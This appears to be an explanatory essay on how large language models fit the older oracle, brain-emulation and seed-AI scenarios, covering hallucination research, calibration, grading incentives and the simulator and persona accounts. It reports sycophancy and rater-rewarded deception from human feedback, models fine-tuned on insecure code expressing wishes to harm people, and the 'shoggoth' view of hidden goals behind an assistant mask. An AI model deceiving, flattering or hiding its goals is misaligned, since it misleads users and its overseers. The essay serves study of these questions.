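# How large language models fit earlier oracle, emulation and seed-AI scenarios

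## The three scenarios and the technology they are compared with

A large language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers. It takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Since about 2020 such models have become central to artificial intelligence (AI). People use them to answer questions, write software and operate other programs, and AI companies use them for part of the research for the next models.

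The literature on advanced AI and its dangers predates large language models, and three imagined systems recur in work from before 2015. An oracle is an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. A seed AI is an AI designed to understand and modify itself, so that it can improve itself repeatedly from a modest start. Many arguments about what could go wrong with AI, and about how to prevent it, assumed one of these systems. Whether those arguments apply to language models depends partly on how well the models fit the descriptions, which are more exact than their popular versions suggest.

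### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom defined the oracle in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom included the oracle among several types, or "castes", of AI. According to *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's digest of the relevant chapter, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign independently pursues open-ended and possibly long-range objectives. Bostrom also discussed tools, roughly meaning software with no goals of its own.

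The definitions are more modest than the names suggest. A harmless AI that did an office job would count as a sovereign, because nobody would give it commands one at a time. One participant in the reading group classified a search engine as a narrow oracle, an industrial robot as a genie, and a self-driving car as a sovereign.

An oracle is defined by its output, which is limited to answers, so it could be a tool with no aims or a rational agent with aims of its own that its builders have confined to answering. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), doubted early on that anyone could build a highly capable oracle without aims. He argued that to give very good answers, a system has to decide what to find out, how to condense what it observes, and which of all possible replies to pick. It also has to improve its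 own source code until it is intelligent enough to do these things well. Each step involves finding one of a few good options among an enormous number of possibilities, which he thought required goals. He believed people miss this because telling someone the time doesn't feel like wanting anything. The argument has some force, but the step about source code applies only to an oracle that reached its ability by rewriting itself, not to one that someone else trained.

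Bostrom did not think the castes differed in what they could ultimately achieve. Each can more or less substitute for the others: people can carry out a blueprint from an oracle, and a genie will answer questions if ordered to. They differ in how people keep control, though ranking them by safety is harder than it looks. A genie seems more dangerous than an oracle, since anyone who means to confine a genie securely might as well deny it access to the world and ask it for plans. But an oracle that works perfectly can still serve a bad master, and a genie differs little from a sovereign. The reading group's digest suggests that the labels reflect how far a system pursues preferences of its own and how much continuing say people have in what it does.

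### Whole brain emulation

The technical report *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original.

A simulation reproduces a system's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal process that causes them. A footnote in the report defines both terms formally. Suppose a system has a state x(t) that changes by a rule f under inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and gives outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with states X(t) and a rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs, and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

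No model of a brain would pass even the test for simulation if the test were applied strictly, because as few as three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until the copy diverges from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore allowed a looser standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. They also distinguished a mind emulation, which is detailed enough to produce the effects of some mind, from a person emulation, which reproduces a particular mind. How much detail each would require is a separate question.

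*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* argued that people could build a brain emulation without understanding intelligence. They would need a database of low-level facts about the brain (cell shapes, connections, the types of synapse) and the local rules by which its state changes from one moment to the next. They would not need to know why a given piece of cortex is organised as it is, and the paper considered it entirely possible to learn everything about the parts without seeing how they produce intelligence. Emulation was an attractive research target because it had a well-defined end point, whereas ordinary AI research, according to the paper, had no clear measure of how far it was from success.

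An emulation is made by scanning a person's brain, so it starts with what that person knew, could do and cared about. A model that lacked these would not behave like the original. The obvious gains beyond this come from running the model faster and copying it. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that copyable brains could have an immense economic effect.

### Seed AI

The idea behind the seed is older than the term. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, those could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher Chalmers, restates this as a succession of generations, each creating a more intelligent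 one. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

He starts his argument from a machine already beyond human level and says little about a weak one that gets there by improving itself. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: seed AI*, a mailing-list message, claimed the term "seed AI" as his own and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a preprint of a book chapter published in 2007, defined it more fully as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". In recursive self-improvement, each gain in an AI's ability helps to produce the next.

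Yudkowsky distinguished a seed AI's self-improvement from ordinary progress by where the gains go. He divided any process of improvement into an improver and the content it works on. Biological evolution accumulates genes and humans accumulate knowledge. In both cases new content makes further content easier to get, but the improver stays roughly constant. The brains behind modern science, for example, are about the same as those of 50,000 years ago. He called such processes weakly self-improving. In strong self-improvement, the gains go into the improver itself. He therefore warned against predicting a seed AI's growth rate from the history of culture. Its progress might be slower than exponential at first and faster later.

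He did not expect a clever trick to replace the hard part. The AI would need some general intelligence before its own contributions counted for anything, and until then people would do nearly all the work. He laid out the division of labour as a sequence of "epochs":

- The AI tunes code about as well as an optimising compiler, a standard program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do.
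- It understands and improves a handful of its own components, but too few to speed up the project noticeably.
- It has taken over a significant part of the programmers' work, while overall progress still depends almost entirely on their creativity.
- Its improvements are of roughly the same kind as theirs, and they remain better at it or have more working time to spend on it.

People stay ahead in all four. *Seed AI*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, gives a stricter description, in which the program rewrites its source code without human intervention and probably begins with minimal intelligence. A system could meet Yudkowsky's 2002 description for years without ever meeting this one.

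In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) assumed by default that a single seed AI would become superintelligent and then reach extreme technology, including molecular manufacturing, in the shortest time physically possible. He recommended that designers plan for a "hard takeoff" of weeks or hours, just as engineers design a bridge to bear more than the expected load, but he also thought a hard takeoff was the most likely outcome. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) debated that expectation at book length in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

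According to the same document, the programmers would supply a seed AI's goals. Listing good behaviour would be less difficult than building an AI that wants to learn what good behaviour is and still wants to after it has redesigned its own mind. Yudkowsky aimed for a goal system that could withstand drastic changes in the AI's intelligence, world-view and architecture.

Yudkowsky and Good had little in common on how to build the starting mind. Yudkowsky wanted a designed system of specialised, interdependent parts. He blamed the failures of AI on the search for one simple principle, and he counted neural networks among the methods that can be trained on many problems without amounting to general intelligence. Good expected "vast artificial neural circuitry" that would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. If the builders chose its parameters well, the network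 would largely handle meaning by itself. It would also have to be fluent in ordinary language, so that people could teach it quickly and it could later teach them. Good foresaw requests for translations and for fine prose and poetry at high speed. Other parts of his sketch have aged less well, such as the miniature radio transmitters that were to link the artificial neurons. Anyone who denies that language models could be seed AIs because they are trained neural networks is relying on Yudkowsky's version of the scenario, since Good's version allows for such networks.

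### Three different questions

The three scenarios are closer to answers to separate questions than to rival forecasts. "Oracle" describes what a system is allowed to do, "emulation" how people make it, and "seed AI" how it grows. A single system can therefore fit two of the descriptions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom listed a self-improving seed as one way to build an oracle, and an emulated scientist who could communicate with the outside world only by answering questions would be both an emulation and an oracle.

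Good's paper already contains all three ideas. It describes an intelligence explosion and a machine that tells people how to keep the machine under control, as an oracle would. It also estimates that simulating every neuron in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per neuron.

| | Oracle | Whole brain emulation | Seed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people build it | Left open; growing it from a seed is one option | They scan a particular brain and model it in software | They design a primitive but complete mind that can understand and modify itself |
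| What it does | Answers questions and nothing else | Behaves as the original brain would | Improves itself; its other activities are left open |
| How it gains ability | Left open | It starts with the original's abilities; faster hardware and copying add to them | Through its programmers at first, then increasingly through its own changes to itself |
| Where its goals come from | Its designers, who may also try to build it without any | The person whose brain they scanned | Its programmers, in a form meant to survive self-modification |

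The three scenarios classify systems by different properties, some of which change more easily than others. Whether a system is an oracle depends on its present use, so an operator can quickly end that status by, for example, connecting the system to a bank account. Whether it is an emulation depends on its origin and inner workings, which stay the same when its use changes. Whether it is a seed AI depends on its design and also on how much of the work of improving the AI it does itself, a share that can rise over time. A single yes or no for all language models would hide these differences.

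### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of one. During the main phase of training, a program gives the network passages from a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code. The network assigns each token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands a probability of coming next. The penalty, called log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The program then adjusts the network's numerical parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens, or trillions for recent models.

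The formula, minus the logarithm of a probability, is old. Good cited it as a measure of the information in a proposition. He also considered estimating the probabilities of events that have never occurred to be one of the main difficulties of his subject. This difficulty arises constantly for a language model, because most long passages it processes are new.

A network that has learned grammar predicts any text better, just as knowing some chemistry helps it predict chemistry textbooks and being able to add helps it predict worked sums. These abilities develop without anyone programming them in, because they lower the penalty for poor predictions. The penalty measures how far the predictions are from what people wrote, whether or not what they wrote was true.

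To produce text, the program picks a token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the passage, and runs the network again on the longer passage. A 500-token reply takes about 500 runs of the network.

### Four stages from 2020 to 2025

Developers have since built on the predictor in three steps. Each later kind of system still contains a network that learned by prediction, and the older kinds remain in use. Each date below is for one well-known example, and laboratories often had prototypes earlier.

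A pretrained model has been trained only to predict the next token. One example is GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI described in May 2020. If a user typed a few English sentences with their French translations, then another English sentence, GPT-3 would usually translate it, because a translation was the likely continuation. It might respond to a question typed on its own with a list of further questions, because questions on web pages often come in lists.

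Further training turns such a model into an assistant, which answers questions and follows instructions in a consistent character. For ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, human trainers wrote sample replies for the model to imitate and then ranked the model's own replies from best to worst. Reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes higher-scoring outputs more likely, then shifted the model towards the kinds of replies the trainers had ranked highly.

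A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop, whose outputs trigger actions and whose inputs include the results. Auto-GPT, an open-source program from March 2023, wrapped such a loop around OpenAI's GPT-4, the same network that answered questions in a chat window. The user typed in a goal, and the model broke it into tasks, issued commands to search the web or write files, and used the results to generate its next command. It often repeated steps without making progress.

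By 2025 agents of this general type were contributing to AI research. In May, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which its Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. One program it improved performs a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini itself. Google DeepMind reported that the new version ran 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

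## Does a pretrained language model answer questions as an oracle would?

An oracle that gives false answers can be worse than no oracle, because people may act on those answers. In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom therefore wanted an oracle to aim for answers that are accurate, informative and understandable to people. If someone asked whether a bridge would hold, an oracle that aimed only at accuracy could reply that it either will or won't, or print the predicted position of every atom in the steel, which no engineer could read. To rule out such replies, its designers would have to specify what people find relevant, how much detail they want and what they mean by their words. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought this required human concepts that nobody knew how to formalise.

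### Human concepts without a definition

Nobody has formalised them since. Language models acquired much of the relevant understanding by learning to predict text. When a web page contains a question and a useful reply, the network lowers its training loss by giving more probability to the sort of reply people write, one that is of the usual length and interprets the question as people did. After training on a vast number of such passages, the network's parameters reflect what people count as a relevant answer, but nobody can extract a definition from those parameters or prove much about them.

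Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, tested language models on 817 questions. To mark the answers automatically, they fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters on about 22,000 answers labelled true or false. When it marked answers from models not represented in its training data, it agreed with human judges 90 to 96 per cent of the time. The training data did include reference answers to the same questions, so part of the task was to recognise a known answer in different words. But in 2012 nobody could specify how to recognise that two differently worded sentences make the same claim.

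A network can represent what people mean by a true and informative answer without producing one. A pretrained model's typical output depends on its training objective.

### What log loss rewards

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the pretraining objective as

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[-\log \hat p(x)]$$

Here p is the probability distribution of the training text, p̂ is the model's distribution, and the expectation is an average over texts drawn from p. A standard identity splits this average into two terms:

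$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = H(p) + D(p \,\|\, \hat p)$$

The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. The divergence D is never negative, and it is zero only when p̂ equals p. The best possible model under log loss therefore reproduces the distribution of the training text, whether or not that text is true.

Suppose that 60 per cent of the texts containing a certain question follow it with a popular misconception and 40 per cent follow it with the truth. If the model gives the misconception a probability q, its average loss is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.6.

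| Probability of the misconception | Probability of the truth | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.673 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.848 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.767 |

When the training text gives the misconception 60% of the time and the truth 40%, a model gets the lowest log loss by matching those shares. Near-certainty about the truth gives about four times that loss, which is also more than near-certainty about the misconception gives. If a network somehow arrived at the right answer, further training on this text would push it back towards 60–40. A program that samples from the matched model will print the misconception six times in ten, and one that always takes the most likely continuation will print it every time.

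However, the share of continuations that give the true answer depends on the text before the question. After a page from a medical journal, it might be 95 per cent, so a user can improve the answers by changing the prompt. On many subjects most writers are right, so the distribution of text is a fair guide to the facts.

Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people get wrong, on matters from law to superstition, to elicit "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that are likely given the training text. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "no comment" passed, and they scored informativeness separately. Together, the two scores are a reasonable test of the 2012 accuracy condition. The best model in the main comparison was the full-size GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged helpful answers. It was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, but both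 truthful and informative on only 21 per cent. A person with internet access was truthful on 94 per cent, and both truthful and informative on 87 per cent.

Larger models generally gave less truthful answers. In one family, the largest was 17 per cent less truthful than a model a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Training on log loss would be expected to have this effect, because a model that predicts human text better also predicts human mistakes better. The choice of questions also lowered the largest GPT-3's score, since for 437 of the 817, Lin and colleagues had discarded candidates that it consistently answered correctly. But the trend also appeared in other model families, and larger models did better on questions with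 the same syntax that did not involve misconceptions. The scores are out of date, since the models are now more than five years old.

### Errors without misconceptions

A pretrained model would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text were true. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing generation with an easier task, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors. In their set-up half the statements come from the (error-free) training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can do the sorting: it labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

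$$\text{error rate in generation} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate in sorting} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if it were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss. The middle term is small whenever there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for each correct one. So a pretrained model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will generate false ones.

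In a simplified version of the argument, the error rate on facts that follow no pattern should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The argument builds on an estimator devised by Alan Turing and published in 1953 by Good, who later imagined the ultraintelligent machine. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be something new as the proportion of observations seen only once.

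*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already argued that good predictors of text should produce such falsehoods, or hallucinations, even under ideal conditions. The title is easy to read too broadly because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a program that answers from a database and a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. Such a program is, however, a very bad model of the training text. The errors come from fitting a finite sample of text closely, which an oracle's designers would have no reason to want as the final objective.

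### janus's case against the label

In 2022 the pseudonymous researcher janus argued that "oracle" was the wrong category for GPT-3 and similar models, partly because predicting text is different from answering questions. The likely continuation of a question may be an answer, but it may also be the rest of a story in which somebody asks it. Training doesn't always favour truth either, since a model that produced only true statements would be poor at predicting fiction or celebrities' posts. Users could get GPT-3 to act like an oracle by writing text whose likely continuation was a correct answer, such as a list of correctly answered questions followed by a new one. But they couldn't know whether a different prompt would have produced a better answer from the same model.

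The other argument is that generation is open-ended, whereas an oracle's task ends when it answers. Pretraining has no fixed division between questions and answers. In "Water boils at 100 degrees", "boils" is the answer when the network predicts it from "Water", and part of the question when the network predicts "at". Since each output can join the next input, the process can continue as long as someone runs it, and where it ends up depends on the text it produces along the way. janus warned that people who thought of the model as an oracle would ask it directly for the solution to a hard problem, when they might do better to have it generate the reasoning first.

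Later systems bear out that warning. Kalai and colleagues asked the assistant DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, went through the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

The point about prediction is hard to rebut if "oracle" means a system that aims at correct answers. The point about open-endedness seems weaker, because the 2012 definition doesn't require an oracle to answer in a single step, and a system that writes ten pages of working before its conclusion is still only answering a question.

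janus also made a large concession. As researchers typically used it, GPT looked exactly like Bostrom's oracle: it sat behind an interface, computed a response only when somebody sent a prompt, typically kept nothing from one call to the next, and returned text. For janus this was a fact about how people had chosen to use the model, and the simulator account was meant to describe what lay underneath. But the 2012 definition is itself about what a system does, so use counts for a good deal. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, had compared text-only systems with the 2012 oracle a year earlier and noted two differences. The newer systems were not restricted to questions and answers, and nobody assumed that they matched human intelligence.

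### How developers trained answering in

Getting a pretrained model to answer questions soon stopped being a practical problem. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 before training ChatGPT in a similar way. The first step, instruction tuning, uses the same log-loss formula as pretraining but trains the model on good replies to instructions. In the second step, human feedback, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict how people rank replies, and its predictions are used as the scores for reinforcement learning.

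GPT-3 could already do many of the tasks that InstructGPT did, but it needed more careful prompting. InstructGPT could also answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although its additional training data contained very few examples of either. This suggests that the extra training mostly made the model more likely to use abilities it already had. On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT was both truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3. It still made up facts, hedged at length on simple questions and accepted false premises in instructions.

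The new objective is closer to an oracle's than log loss is, but it rewards what raters approve of, and raters approve of some falsehoods. Kenton and colleagues define deception without requiring intent. A false message is deceptive if the receiver responds as if it were true and the response benefits the sender. They suggest counting a lower loss or a higher reward as the benefit. By that definition, a false reply that a rater believes and ranks highly would be deceptive, while a pretrained model's falsehoods are only errors, because log loss doesn't depend on a reader's reaction. Human feedback also produces sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with the user, according to *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a recent guide for life scientists. A scientist who asks an assistant to criticise a favourite interpretation may get approval instead.

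### What happened to calibration

An oracle that cannot always be right should at least indicate how likely it is to be right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain, and the same test applies to the probabilities a model gives to answers A, B, C and D. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and much worse calibration after reinforcement learning. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the same pattern as general.

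Good calibration after pretraining is consistent with the TruthfulQA results, because log loss calibrates a model to its training text. On exam subjects the text is mostly right, so a model that matches the text also matches the facts. The text is often wrong on the questions in TruthfulQA, and no model did significantly better than random guessing on the multiple-choice version.

The damage from human feedback was at first partly reversible. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a model trained this way looked very miscalibrated, but that setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tasks. The program divides the network's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. At 2.5, odds of 99 to 1 shrink to about 6 to 1, or 86 per cent. Since one setting worked across tasks, the training had apparently made the model's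 probabilities too extreme without erasing the information in them. The paper cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

Most people who use an assistant never see its probabilities, so they can learn of its doubt only from its wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested a publicly available reward model on differently phrased answers. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, answers with an expression of certainty 0.82, and answers with an expression of doubt −1.86. Reinforcement learning against those scores would train a model to leave out expressions of doubt, though other reward models may differ. The paper also found that the language models it tested still favoured expressions of certainty over expressions of doubt at the highest temperature setting, so raising the temperature, the remedy for miscalibrated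 probabilities, does not fix the wording.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations persist after this training partly because of how researchers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so abstaining never gives a higher expected score than guessing. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

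OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and abstained on the other 52 per cent. The older model has the higher accuracy, but if each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4.

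The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75 per cent for a penalty of three. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, as an oracle should, but they still answered far too often. With penalties of three and nine points, all four had negative scores, which is worse than a program would have done by answering every question with "I don't know".

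They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, it cut errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would leave it out. With the scoring rule included in the question, it improved the scores of all four models. This supports the claim that the usual grading discourages a useful fix. The test doesn't measure how much of the hallucination in released models comes from grading rather than from human feedback or gaps in knowledge. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer.

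### The newest measurements

The best models have quickly become more reliable on factual questions. The AA-Omniscience benchmark, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, consists of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. When the first version appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led that version with 44, Artificial Analysis reported. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy, which lowers most scores, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads it with 54.

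A model that answers more questions correctly is still not necessarily better at declining to answer the rest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the October version, 68 per cent, and a net score of 46. That implies it answered about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly, or roughly two-thirds of those it did not get right. Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to only 4 per cent of the questions it did not get right, the lowest rate on the board, but its net score was no higher than 46, so it answered fewer than half of all the questions correctly.

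Results on narrower tests are more mixed. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, from July 2026, asked 57 models about 200 invented species names and explicitly allowed them to reply that the species was unknown. The share of made-up classifications ran from 0.5 per cent for gpt-5-nano to 92 per cent for a small Llama model. The larger gpt-5 did slightly worse than gpt-5-nano, so size does not determine whether a model declines to answer. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that between 3.63 and 5.02 per cent of the software packages that five models mentioned while writing code were invented, depending on the model. The best of the five did about as well as the best model of 2024. None of the five was among the strongest models of 2026, so the result is weak evidence about the frontier, but it suggests that progress on general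 knowledge tests need not carry over to every kind of question.

### Which conditions each system meets

The answer differs between a pretrained model and an assistant, and also between the conditions.

| Condition for an oracle | Pretrained model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| It returns text when asked and does nothing else | Met, if people use it only that way | Met, until someone connects it to tools |
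| It answers the question it receives | Met only when the prompt makes an answer the likely continuation | Usually met |
| It has a working grasp of what people find informative and understandable | Largely met, through text | Largely met, and training favours such answers |
| It aims at the truth | Not met: log loss favours whatever mixture the text contains | Met only in part: ratings and test scores stand in for truth |
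| It indicates when it does not know | Partly met: its probabilities often show this, but its text need not | Partly met: it sometimes abstains, but too rarely |

Neither system fully meets the condition that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom started from, that an oracle aims to be accurate. They doubted that anyone could convey to a machine what an informative answer is, but language models learned most of that from text. The harder problem has been that developers lack a training signal that tracks truth on questions whose answers nobody can check. For arithmetic and much of programming, a program can check the answer, so developers can reward correctness directly. For a question such as whether a new drug will prove safe over twenty years, the kind people would most want to ask an oracle, developers have to rely on what people have written and what raters find convincing.

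## The simulator account and proposals to build an oracle from a predictor

In 2022 janus rejected "oracle" and the other established labels for GPT-3 and similar models, arguing that each describes what designers have optimised a system to do. A genie carries out commands, but GPT-3 predicts human text, in which almost anything may follow a command, including another command. A tool such as a route planner has a particular task, but nobody optimised GPT-3 for any of the tasks that people later found for it.

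The term "agent" failed for a different reason. Reinforcement learning trains a network to bring about some result, so the trained network is itself the agent that people see acting. GPT-3, by contrast, is distinct from the agents that appear in its output. If a prompt describes a desperate smuggler, GPT-3 will write a character who plans bribes and border crossings. The smuggler disappears when the scene changes, and the same network can go on to produce the customs officer who makes the arrest.

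janus therefore proposed a new category. A simulator is a model that has learned from recorded data to predict what comes next, and that generates a continuation when a program runs it repeatedly on its own output. A simulacrum is anything the generated text depicts, such as a person, a chatbot or a thunderstorm. The comparison is with physics. The laws of physics govern every movement of a student's pen, but nobody concludes from a wrong answer that physics has failed the exam. In the same way, a wrong answer from GPT-3 belongs to one simulacrum, and a different prompt may produce another that gets the question right. On janus's strict definition, the training penalty must score each prediction against what actually came next, as log loss does, and must ignore any later effects of the prediction.

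### The prediction orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. janus derived a counterpart for predictors, the prediction orthogonality thesis, which needs three premises:

1. Agents can have any combination of intelligence and goal.
2. A good enough predictor can in principle predict what an agent will do, given evidence about that agent.
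3. A predictive objective rewards a match with the agent's behaviour, whatever the agent wants.

A model trained only to predict can therefore simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill up to its own. For example, a model that predicts chess games well can reproduce a beginner's blunders, but a weak model cannot reproduce a grandmaster's best moves.

Suppose a prompt has two characters haggling over a used van. Vera wants to sell it for as much as she can, and Tom wants to buy it for as little as he can. The same network, with the same parameters, generates every word of the dialogue. The likely continuations mention the new tyres when Vera is due to speak and the rust when Tom is. A network that aimed at a high price would write Tom's lines badly, and one that aimed at a low price would write Vera's badly. If the network writes both characters well, it has no goal about the price,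 or none that affects the text. Adding to the prompt that Tom has never bought a vehicle before should make him a worse negotiator without changing the network.

The example supports the thesis, but it doesn't rule out every goal. A novelist who writes both sides of a quarrel can still have a separate goal, such as selling the book.

### One agent behind the roles, or none

The writer Gwern remarked that long-time users of GPT come to see it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. janus replied that an agent that valued correct predictions would try to make text easier to predict, improve itself, and avoid being switched off, and that GPT does none of these things. Pretraining gives no reason to expect such behavior, because the training program never samples the network's output and so never rewards the network for the output's consequences. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex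 Ten, gives the example of a person who has to predict the text of a manuscript and might phone the librarian at Oxford to ask what it says. GPT just predicts the text, even though ChatGPT could probably explain how to make the call.

The reply works against an agent that cares about its future accuracy. But an agent that cared only about the next token would produce the same text as a simulator, so no one could tell the two apart from their output. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed describing a chatbot as playing a role, which avoids the question. People can then say what the character believes or wants without attributing human beliefs or wants to the network.

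Unlike GPT-3, an assistant keeps to one character most of the time. Alexander concluded that GPT could still only simulate, and that human feedback had made it simulate a single character, the helpful, harmless and honest assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's research blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) defend a more cautious version. They propose that a network learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Further training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the product behaves. They don't claim that the idea is original, and they are unsure how complete it is. In a short public statement, *persona selection model*, Anthropic adds that human-like behaviour appears to be the default, and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it.

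The main dispute is over what else might be at work in the network besides the simulated characters. In what Marks and colleagues call the operating system view, the network is a neutral engine and only the characters it simulates pursue goals. In the shoggoth view, named after an alien monster, the network has goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which training produces a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up, which would mislead users even though neither character lied.

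### Evidence from training, internals and a coin

If further training selects a character, teaching a model one narrow habit should also bring out other traits of people who have that habit. Several experiments that Marks and colleagues review show this. Models trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people. When the prompts in the training examples asked for insecure code, this wider change did not occur, although the code was essentially the same. In another experiment, training on archaic bird names led a model to state that the United States has 38 states, which was true for part of the nineteenth century. These results make sense if each training example acts as evidence about who is speaking, whereas general damage to the network would not explain them well.

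Measurements inside the networks support the same conclusion. In a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned, researchers found an internal feature that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. The feature is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Marks and colleagues caution that current methods may detect patterns left over from pretraining more easily than new ones, which would bias the evidence towards their account.

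A hidden agent with stable goals should show some sign of them outside the chat format. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue markers, it continued with lines of formatting code, as if the request had come from inside a data file. A pretrained model might do the same. This is only weak evidence against the strongest shoggoth views, because an agent could have goals that a request for a poem does not activate.

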